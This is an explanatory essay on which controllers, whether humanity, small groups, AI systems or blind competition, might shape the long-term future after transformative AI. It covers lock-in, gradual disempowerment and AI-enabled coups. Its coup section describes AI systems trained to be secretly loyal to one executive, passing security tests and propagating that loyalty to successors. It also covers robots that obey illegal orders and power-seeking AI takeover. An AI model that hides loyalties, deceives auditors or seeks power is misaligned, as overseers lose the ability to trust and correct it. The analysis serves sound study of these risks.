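# The values and moral reliability of whoever will control the long-term future

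## Who could control the long-term future, and what using it well would mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do almost all the work humans now do, and so changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whoever holds power when it arrives might keep it for a very long time. A controller is any person, group, institution or AI system whose choices direct a large share of future resources. Moral reliability is how dependably a controller would use power well when nobody can force it to. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about which controllers are likely and how morally reliable each would be.

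Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *No Easy Eutopia* that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. They think that settlement beyond the solar system could become possible within years or decades if AI sets off an industrial explosion, and that the first settlers would capture nearly all the resources humanity will ever have.

### How control could become permanent

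So far, rulers have always eventually lost power. The philosopher William MacAskill explains why in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Rulers die, and they cannot fix the next generation's values or build institutions that reliably pursue their goals after they are gone. New technology, natural disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals then disrupt what remains of their rule. Advanced AI could weaken nearly all of these obstacles to lasting control at once.

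MacAskill takes the central mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any human job.) If one power dominated the world and wanted a constitution to last forever, it could train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It could then put that AGI in charge of the police and the army, or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that do not. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places so no single attack could destroy them all. Because the enforcing systems would learn as they worked and might drift, the ruling power would periodically reload the original AGI and check them against it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts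 of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

Lock-in is a state in which certain values or rulers stay in place for a very long time because nothing left in the world can displace them. Finnveden and his co-authors define the moment of lock-in as a drop in uncertainty, when the range of values with a real chance of winning out among the powerful becomes much smaller. MacAskill finds the word awkward because it suggests a trap with no exit, whereas one of the cases that worries him most is a ruler who could change course at any time but never wants to. Permanence can also come in steps. A government that is safe for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more.

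The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of this. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that stable values everywhere would require one power to take over and impose its will, which could happen only through "foom", in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, and adds that any ruler of Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That second objection matters little to anyone who cares about the first billion years. The first is stronger, but values could also be locked in without a single ruler, through treaties between countries or because star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever claims them first keeps them. MacAskill's personal guess is that uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons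 other than extinction or AI takeover.

### Four candidates

Broad humanity stays in control if billions of people keep a real say. For example, AI systems might enforce a treaty on all the large states, while most of those states continue to hold elections and every living person has an equal claim to the star systems that spacecraft will later reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an equal division of space as one possible rule, but they have reservations because many claims would go to people who have no use for them, waste them, or do harm with them.

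MacAskill's example of Stalin illustrates how a small group could control the long-term future. If Stalin had been able in the 1950s to upload his mind to a computer, or to train an AI that closely imitated his personality, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would not have aged, and no successor would have denounced him. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. The group might also be the leaders of a company or country who used AI to seize power.

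AI systems might themselves end up controlling the long-term future. The philosopher Bales describes the usual scenario in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Companies and armies install AI nearly everywhere, until the systems outnumber people and outperform them in many fields. Some of these systems pursue goals, and because money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, they gather more of each. If engineers have not worked out how to give them goals that respect human flourishing, people lose their influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and distinguishes it from a coup in which some humans use AI against the rest, because humans still make the decisions after a coup. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while the two researchers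 who shared the prize with him, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he considers the case for the most radical outcomes speculative.

The long-term future may also end up under no one's control. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. This can happen even if no one is wicked. In one of his scenarios, digital minds, which are easy to copy and modify, compete for work. The best workers multiply, and over many rounds the population's goals move away from anything people at the start would have wanted.

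Different kinds of control could coexist, and one could turn into another. If territory is easy to defend, a democracy, a dictatorship and a society of AIs could each hold its own for a very long time. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a change in which a society, with good intentions, gives digital beings full rights, including the vote. The digital population then grows much faster than the human one, and humanity at large is eventually outvoted and loses control.

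### Values, will and competence

A controller needs good values, the will to act on them, and the competence to succeed, and it can have any two without the third. Suppose digital minds can suffer. One ruler might think their suffering does not matter. Another might accept that it matters but keep profiting from it, much as people accept that they ought to give to charity but do not. A government might care and intend to act, yet rely on AI advisers that its officials have trained, half knowingly, to give convenient answers, and so wrongly conclude that digital minds are mere tools. Moorhouse and MacAskill list all three as ways a future society could go wrong.

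Better technology would probably help most with competence. MacAskill expects advanced AI to improve forecasting and help leaders make fewer unforced errors. Assadi, though, leaves open whether anyone could know enough about long-run consequences to choose a future at all. If MacAskill is right, a controller's values will matter more than they do now, because fewer mistakes would stop the controller from getting what they want, whether that is good or bad.

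Good conduct in the past is a poor guide to values, because some of it comes from character and some from outside pressure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy as a defining practice in the nineteenth century. The American federal government pressed the church hard to stop, and in 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. Compliance can therefore grow into belief, but we learn very little from this episode about what the church would have done if it had governed alone. A ruler whose power is locked in does govern alone, and never has to justify a moral view to anyone who disagrees, or even hear the opposing argument. When elected politicians behave decently while voters, courts and rivals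 watch them, that is poor evidence of how they would behave with locked-in power.

### Three standards for using resources well

The least demanding standard is that a controller commits no atrocities, such as mass killing, enslavement or torture. A controller could meet this standard and still leave most people poor.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's "common-sense utopia" ranks much higher. They imagine a hundred billion people alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, and able to choose among many cultures and communities. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Most people's idea of an ideal future is probably something like this.

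The most demanding standard is a near-best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill define using a scale. Extinction is 0, and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. A near-best future scores at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" one at least 0.5.

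They claim that even 0.5 is a narrow target, and that common-sense utopia probably misses it. One argument is that a single flaw can take away much of a society's value without its members noticing. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. In a toy model where many things have to go right together, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, about 7 per cent as much.

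The other argument goes through moral theories by type. On a linear view, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. The best uses of resources may also be many times better than merely good ones, so to achieve most of that value, a controller would have to find almost exactly the right use and repeat it nearly everywhere.

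Value might instead have a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is practically linear over that range, and the conclusion is the same as in the linear case. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how one adds up good and bad. If they are counted separately, each with its own limit, one star system's worth of misery in a universe of flourishing is enough to pull the score below 0.5. If the bad is subtracted from the good before the ceiling is applied, a wide range of futures count as mostly great. But on that view, if a million galaxies of good exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy solar system would lift the total from no better than extinction to mostly great, which is hard to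 believe.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much weight the linear view deserves. In an example from the same essay, someone divides her belief equally among three utilitarian views, one that puts no ceiling on value and two that do. Common-sense utopia, the future that most people would describe, scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the others. A plain average gives about 0.53, which makes that future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the plain average because the unbounded view would lose nearly all its influence whenever astronomers discovered that the universe was larger than they had thought, which seems absurd. The methods they find more plausible give that view more weight. Their reply is reasonable, though they admit that such comparisons are difficult and don't draw a strong conclusion. Someone who is confident that free and happy lives around one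 star are most of what matters can fairly set aside the claim that a great future is a narrow target.

A future with a low score also need not be bleak. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against taking "a tiny fraction of the best" to mean barren or neutral, since our own world with all its pain removed might be only that good.

If the claim is right, though, the quality of the controller matters a great deal. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) assumes an 80 per cent chance that humanity avoids catastrophe this century and, if it does, a future 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. These numbers are close to his own views. Removing all the risk of catastrophe would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Raising the surviving future from 10 per cent to 100 per cent would add 72 per cent (80 per cent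 of 90 per cent), 36 times as much. He concedes that improving the future may be much harder than protecting it.

The same controller can pass one standard and fail another. A careful world government that ended war, disease and want but kept everyone inside the solar system would commit no atrocities and deliver common-sense utopia. On a linear view, it would also waste almost all the value the future could have held. A clique that murdered its rivals and then filled the galaxies with exactly the right kind of life would have committed an atrocity, but its future might still score above 0.9 on a linear view, because crimes on one planet barely change the total at that scale. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust linear views. Either way, it is a reason not to use the near-best standard in place of the other two.

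### Wanting what is best, whatever it is

People may well hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought's essay on convergence gives the example of aeroplanes: very few ways of shaping metal produce one, but they are common because engineers wanted machines that fly. The narrow-target claim describes what happens when people try no harder than they do today to promote the good *de dicto*, that is, to bring about the best outcome as such.

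Moorhouse and MacAskill explain the difference between promoting the good *de re* and *de dicto* through a woman called Alice, who helps the poor, fights racism or supports a friend, and believes that what she is doing is best. Suppose she learned that something else was best. If she would carry on as before, she promotes the good *de re*, because she cares about these particular things, which may well be good, but not about doing what is best. If she would change course, she promotes the good *de dicto*, and she also has a motive to find out whether she is mistaken. Attachment to decent particular things may be enough to avoid atrocities. But nobody yet knows what a near-best future contains, and a controller devoted to today's list of good causes would have no reason to look beyond it. A controller who wanted what is best would have a reason to look, but might still not find it.

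Saying that someone is mistaken about values seems to assume moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. Antirealism is the view that there are none. MacAskill uses realist language but holds that an antirealist can usually translate it, by replacing "the correct moral view" with the preferences she would have after idealised reflection, meaning reflection with full information, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning. So Alice can be wrong on either view. But if antirealism is true, two people's reflection might lead them to different preferences, and a future that is near-best by one person's standards could then be almost worthless by the other's. If instead everyone's reflection led to the same place and moved them to act, even a global dictator would have a good chance of using the world's resources well. Moorhouse and MacAskill do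 not expect this, though they report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts did.

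## Whether anyone will be in control: competition and selection

There may be no controller whose values shape the long-term future. Competition might decide what happens instead, for example if digital minds compete for work. Assadi thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out such an evolutionary future, though he calls nearly all of the specifics he offers very speculative.

### What counts as an evolutionary future

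Assadi counts a future as evolutionary only if it differs persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand. He excludes bargained compromises, because if three great powers negotiate a future that none of them likes best, they have still chosen it. He also excludes competition set up on purpose, such as firms competing for customers under rules a society has adopted, and near-term extinction, although many extinction risks come from failures to cooperate.

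The definition concerns choice, so an evolutionary future could turn out well. It also covers only what people wanted before the change. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi expects the inhabitants of almost any future to find their world reasonable, because many things work better when the people involved like them. If competition shaped workers to love endless work, they would be content, but that wouldn't mean anyone earlier had chosen that life.

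Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger, and when the two fought over land the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, and Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to decide together, across whole continents, whether to farm.

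He offers this as a plausible reading of genetic studies, and early farmers left no written accounts that could confirm it. Even if he is right, farming eventually made industrial societies possible, and most people in them live longer and more comfortably than foragers did. So a change that nobody chose may have improved life in the end, even if it first made life worse for hundreds of generations.

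Competition could produce a lasting result in two ways. First, technology could stop improving. Industry overtook farming because technology kept changing what was advantageous, so if that change ends, whatever practices are most competitive at that point could last indefinitely. Second, competition could change what the competitors value. Even if they later gained the power to stop competing and choose their future, they would by then want different things. Assadi uses Hanson's example of many groups racing to settle space. Groups that spend resources on anything except expansion fall behind, and being first to a place brings a lasting advantage, so settlers who mainly want to copy themselves come to own more and more of the universe.

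### Three conditions that could prevent it

A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that nobody wants but that bring an advantage. National elites might create one voluntarily by ceding power to global institutions, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar jump could take the United States or China from its current share to 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

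Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a single ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the water into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one spot each day. They watched one another, and no outside authority had to enforce the rules. States have similarly coordinated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

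Agreements about power are harder. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would win a war with 60 per cent probability, and they divide the disputed territory accordingly. The territory makes the favoured country even stronger, so it can demand more. Rivals might solve this by jointly building machines to enforce the deal, but each would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged them. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for a fictional nuclear disarmament treaty. The code had to let a country cheat while looking innocent to expert judges, and the winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as real warheads. He therefore doubts the common view among futurists that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily.

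If defenders had a strong advantage, a group could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly cut groups of galaxies off from each other. To benefit from this isolation, a group has to survive the competition until then.

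Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. As an illustration, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 is about 0.25. This assumes that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first, and a 20 per cent chance that one of them does would lower the result to about 0.2. An estimate below 1 per cent requires high confidence that each condition will hold, roughly 80 per cent even supposing that the others had failed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

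The argument's weak point is its claim that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Competition might push the world somewhere people would have chosen anyway. It might also be too weak to matter much. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restriction probably slows their economic growth, and religions and constitutions have kept apparently useless features for centuries. AI systems with stable goals might also let each competitor keep its original values, though it would still have to spend resources on keeping up. If these possibilities reduce the chance of an evolutionary future without the three conditions to 50 per cent, the lower bound in the example falls from 0.25 to about 0.12, which is much less alarming but still too high to dismiss.

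### What selection could remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes how competition could remove what makes life worth living while the economy kept growing. In his scenario, some people upload their minds to computers and make many copies. To save effort, the copies start to outsource their mental work, buying arithmetic from one supplier, language from another, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to do these things themselves enjoy it but are less efficient, so they gradually lose ground. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

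In a second scenario the workers remain conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because non-stop drudgery is more productive. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that play would survive as a signal of fitness, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit animal has the resources to grow. Much display of this kind serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying would not need to do. Auditors could also check a mind's abilities using fewer resources than a song or a dance would take to demonstrate them.

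Even if people who kept their leisure survived in the same numbers, they could own an ever smaller share of the world's resources. On a linear view of value, that would be almost as bad as extinction. Bostrom argues that past progress gives us little reason to trust that evolution will keep going in a good direction, though he doesn't claim that any of this is likely.

He also thinks it would be hopeless to try to stop ruthless competitors from appearing, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead. A society would have to change the incentives, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy things. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. The term is broad enough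 to cover a stable alliance of great powers, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code, so it includes Assadi's first two conditions. They differ over defence. A strong defensive advantage would protect what a leisured society already held, but the unclaimed galaxies would still go to whoever expanded fastest.

Most people today live well above subsistence and do many things that have nothing to do with survival, which seems to be evidence against all this. Assadi reports Hanson's answer that we live in a brief "dreamtime" in which economic growth has outpaced population growth, so people can keep customs and beliefs that bring them no advantage. A subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will not survive long, but someone in a rich country can be wrong about foreign politics without suffering for it.

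The dreamtime might end for two reasons. First, growth from better technology must eventually slow, because with fixed laws of nature there is probably a best way to do most things. Second, digital minds could double their numbers in days. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of time, while unrestricted copying is exponential. Average income would then fall back towards subsistence.

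The first reason is fairly strong over a long enough period, but it is not enough to bring back subsistence, because population also has to keep growing. Assadi considers it an open question whether groups with many children will reverse the fall in human birth rates. With digital minds, a return to subsistence depends on whether anyone can limit copying, which again would require government or coordination.

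### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to do the work. If AI systems do the work better, that reason disappears. People could then lose control of the future without a coup or uploaded minds, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

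In the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. People mostly produce things for other people. If machines replaced workers, wages would shrink, and so would the share of production that met human wants. Firms that insisted on human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't. People might still grow richer in absolute terms, through welfare payments or shares, while losing influence over the economy. In a worse case, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

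Culture has so far depended on humans to carry it. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that wrote, chose and passed on ideas among themselves would remove that limit. A small early example of a pattern passing from one AI system to others is "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting.

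States, too, have depended on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed."

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to repair a damaged economy, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, would make citizens depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. Asking the state to protect culture would likewise give it more power over what citizens think. Both remedies rely more heavily on the state, which is under the same pressure as the economy and culture.

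Critics have questioned whether this would be a loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI systems with the right goals could be a very good outcome and might even increase our effective control. This is a fair objection to the view that all delegation is a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that human influence could shrink. Their case that people could never recover it is weaker, and rests largely on the claim that automated police and armies could stop any protest before it began.

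People might also use politics to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. The timing matters because votes have less influence once officials rely on AI systems to draft and explain laws. But the tax alone would leave people dependent on the state for income, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

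*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is close or certain, since any delay would give institutions time to adapt. It is a weaker objection to the mechanism, because firms and governments would face the same incentives if AI eventually replaced most human work, even after interruptions.

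The process might also start before AI systems can compete with people on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams' work reflects human values less well than the work of people alone, but is cheaper or better in other ways, important work could drift away from what people value while humans still do part of it.

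Much depends on whether good advice would help people act together. Duvenaud calls honest AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that governments would let citizens have advisers willing to organise an effective protest against them. Even with good advice, people can foresee a disaster and fail to stop it, as with some wars. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says the main question is whether collective action becomes easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a superb AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make irreversible threats before the others could. Nobody has tested this with systems of that ability, so Assadi's second condition remains very uncertain.

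### Which values selection would favour

If competition does continue, it might not eliminate kindness. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, discusses the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. She can compete just as hard now and use what she gains for good deeds later. Christiano notes that Carl Shulman had made a similar argument about space settlement.

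Patient people may even gain influence, because investors who spend less now accumulate more, and people who care about government in a hundred years can work for lasting political power. Suppose patient altruists own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and everyone earns a 5 per cent annual return. If the altruists spend 1 per cent of their wealth each year and everyone else spends 4 per cent, the altruists will own about 16 per cent of all wealth after a century and about 78 per cent after two. Christiano expects that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually disappear, and that preferences about society over the longest timescales will dominate.

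The calculation works because these people are patient. It would come out the same if they wanted to glorify a nation or spread a religion. Tomasik adds that egoists can be patient too, especially if they expect to live for billions of years. He also sees no obvious way that caring about the next million years would help anyone displace corporations and wealthy people who already plan strategically. He thinks altruism could survive as a minority value. Cooperation between powerful agents should last because it benefits both sides, but compassion for those who can offer nothing in return, such as animals, might not.

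Saving may also take too long. In the example above, the patient altruists would own only about 2.4 per cent of wealth after thirty years. If a government or company used advanced AI to lock in its rule within a few decades, saving would have had almost no effect by then. Faster growth would shorten the wait only if everyone else spent most of their extra income instead of reinvesting it. Altruists could try to influence the first powerful AI systems directly, but Tomasik points out that rich egoists and armies will try to do the same.

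Patient altruists would also have to stop postponing their good deeds eventually. If the competition never ended, anyone who stopped to spend resources on happy lives would fall behind, so many well-meaning agents would keep preparing to do good indefinitely. They would need an agreement or a secure defence before they could safely begin. The argument from patience therefore gives some hope that good values would survive a long competition, but it still depends on something ending that competition.

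Ending competition has dangers of its own. Assadi warns that a world government could become a global tyranny, and he cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that such a regime could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Tomasik argues that evolution has caused enormous suffering, but that suffering could continue without it. A unified civilisation might run detailed simulations of wild nature, including all the pain that animals feel, or build minds that learn through something like pain because it helps them learn quickly. He would still be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, because there would be less conflict and less pressure to learn as fast as possible. How much suffering remained would depend on what the people or systems in charge decided to build.

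## How a small group could gain control, and what has restrained rulers

Competition could also end if a few people seize control. Until now, anyone taking over a country has needed soldiers to hold the capital and officials to run the ministries, and these people could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could make such helpers unnecessary, so that a small group, or even one person, could carry out a coup, including in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They make no claim about how many people would want to do this.

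### How AI could replace a ruler's helpers

An AI company could soon control a very large workforce of AI systems. By 2030 the largest company may have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second, and estimates of what a human brain performs range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between 1 million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³), all working day and night. About 20 million people worldwide work full time in research and development.

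A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human staff, but engineers could train an AI workforce to obey one person. Davidson and colleagues describe how this could happen in an army without anyone planning a coup. As tension with a rival country rises, the army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must have the robots' obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but in their hurry they don't make clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will in some situations carry out an illegal order that many soldiers would have refused.

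AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its engineers with AI systems that answer to him. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the army buys systems that pass every security test but would join a coup if he ordered one. In 2025 developers could already train AI systems to deceive their users, though the deception was basic and easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too, but outside auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or might not be allowed to see its training data.

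Even if no army used AI, a few people could gain power by having far better systems than everyone else. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. A rival four months behind would then have systems about as far behind the leader's as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. Once AI did the research, fewer employees at the leading company would need access to its best systems, so perhaps only the executives would keep it. They could use these systems to design weapons or hack into military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

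One reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the same work, objects in a comment that anyone who takes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use people to control it. The reader is right that a ruler who stopped depending on people would depend on machines instead. If the machines had goals of their own, the ruler might soon lose power to them. But this dependence would restrain the ruler only if the machines would refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, which would replace some of the protection that human soldiers and officials now provide.

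### How concentrated AI development was in 2025

By April 2025, only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The United States was at the frontier of AI, and Davidson and colleagues thought China might reach it later. A US congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which could put the most advanced work under a single authority.

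Few formal limits applied to what these companies did internally. Some had promised to share information about what their systems could do, in some cases including unreleased ones, but nothing required them to publish it. The companies also used new models themselves for months before the public could. A head of state faces courts and a legislature, but in a war or another emergency might be able to introduce AI systems with very little oversight.

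It was unclear whether the number of leading developers would shrink. The cost of developing the most advanced models was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which favoured the richest companies. But the computing power needed to reach any level of ability was falling about threefold a year, so poorer groups could often catch up within a year or two. Only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. If AI began to speed up its own development, however, a delay of one or two years could be far too long.

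### Why rulers have had to serve other people

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors developed selectorate theory to explain how rulers' need for supporters affects their actions. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) summarises the theory. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the privileges of power. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. The theory assumes that leaders want first to stay in power and then to control as much of the country's money as they can.

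Suppose a ruler has 100 million dollars to spend on supporters. If he needs 100 generals, he can give each of them a million. If he needs 5 million voters, he can give each only 20 dollars, and most of them would probably value clean water or honest courts more. So a ruler who needs many supporters provides public goods, which benefit everyone, while a ruler who needs only a few pays them privately.

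The size of the selectorate affects how much a ruler has to pay his supporters. If a rival would pick 100 new supporters at random from 10,000 officers, a general who changed sides would have only a 1 per cent chance of being among them, so he would probably stay loyal even if the ruler kept most of the money. If the coalition is half the selectorate, a supporter who switches has a 50 per cent chance of being in the next one, so the leader has to spend nearly everything on keeping people satisfied. According to the theory, this is why leaders who govern well often lose office quickly while leaders who govern badly can last for decades.

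Autocrats are most vulnerable in their first year or two, before their supporters know whether they can deliver. During this time they have a reason to govern like democrats, but afterwards they can stop. They can do what they like with any money they don't need for their supporters. Bueno de Mesquita names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as civic-minded autocrats, but he thinks most are not, and that even well-meaning ones often have bad ideas. Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to help the poor, but his Great Leap Forward and Cultural Revolution nearly bankrupted China.

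A leader would want the smallest possible coalition of supporters and the largest possible selectorate, the pool of people from which the coalition is drawn. Selectorate theory predicts that rulers widen their coalition when they mainly fear a revolt and shrink it when they mainly fear a coup (Smith 2023). An army of loyal machines could protect a ruler against both. He could then rule without a coalition, which no dictator has ever done, and spend the entire budget as he pleased.

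The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Its measure of coalition size is derived from common measures of democracy, so the two overlap heavily. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the original tests attributed to coalition size any effect it shared with democracy. When they included democracy and national income as ordinary control variables, the coefficient for the effect of coalition size on government spending changed from 2.32 to −4.47, meaning that a larger coalition went with lower spending, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

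Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted this criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a better measure from different data and compared it with eight standard measures of regime type. The new measure generally accounted better for what governments provide. These results are encouraging, but they come from the people who proposed the theory.

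The dispute matters because democracies also differ from autocracies in their norms and culture, which could help explain why their leaders serve the public. If leaders do so only because they need public support, they could stop once they no longer need it. If norms are a large part of the reason, a leader who grew up with them might continue to behave well, at least for a while.

### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

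Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State. In Belgium he had to work with an elected parliament. At first only about 2 per cent of Belgians could vote (137,000 of nearly 6 million), but this was fairly democratic for the time. He later backed a much wider franchise. Belgian workers gained the right to strike in 1873. Leopold supported a large programme of road and railway building in 1886 and an 1889 law that banned the employment of children under twelve.

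In the Congo, which he never visited, Leopold depended on almost nobody except the armed men he hired. The men of his police force, the Force Publique, earned low wages and large commissions for delivering rubber. They beat, mutilated or killed people who missed their quotas, and cut off hands as proof that they had killed rebels, many of whom had only resisted forced labour. Leopold's agents maimed Congolese children during the same years that he was helping to protect Belgian children from factory work. In 1904 the British consul Roger Casement estimated that up to 3 million people had died, and the historian Adam Hochschild later estimated as many as 10 million.

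Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the Congo shows Leopold's real character, because he inherited the Belgian system but could design the Congolese one himself. But Leopold may have cared about Belgians and not at all about Africans, in which case he would have treated the two countries differently even with equal power over both. Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out racism by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in the Congo in 1965, ruled for 32 years with a small coalition, and also stole and killed on a huge scale. Racism can't explain what Mobutu did, but two rulers can do similar things for different reasons, so it could still explain much of what Leopold did.

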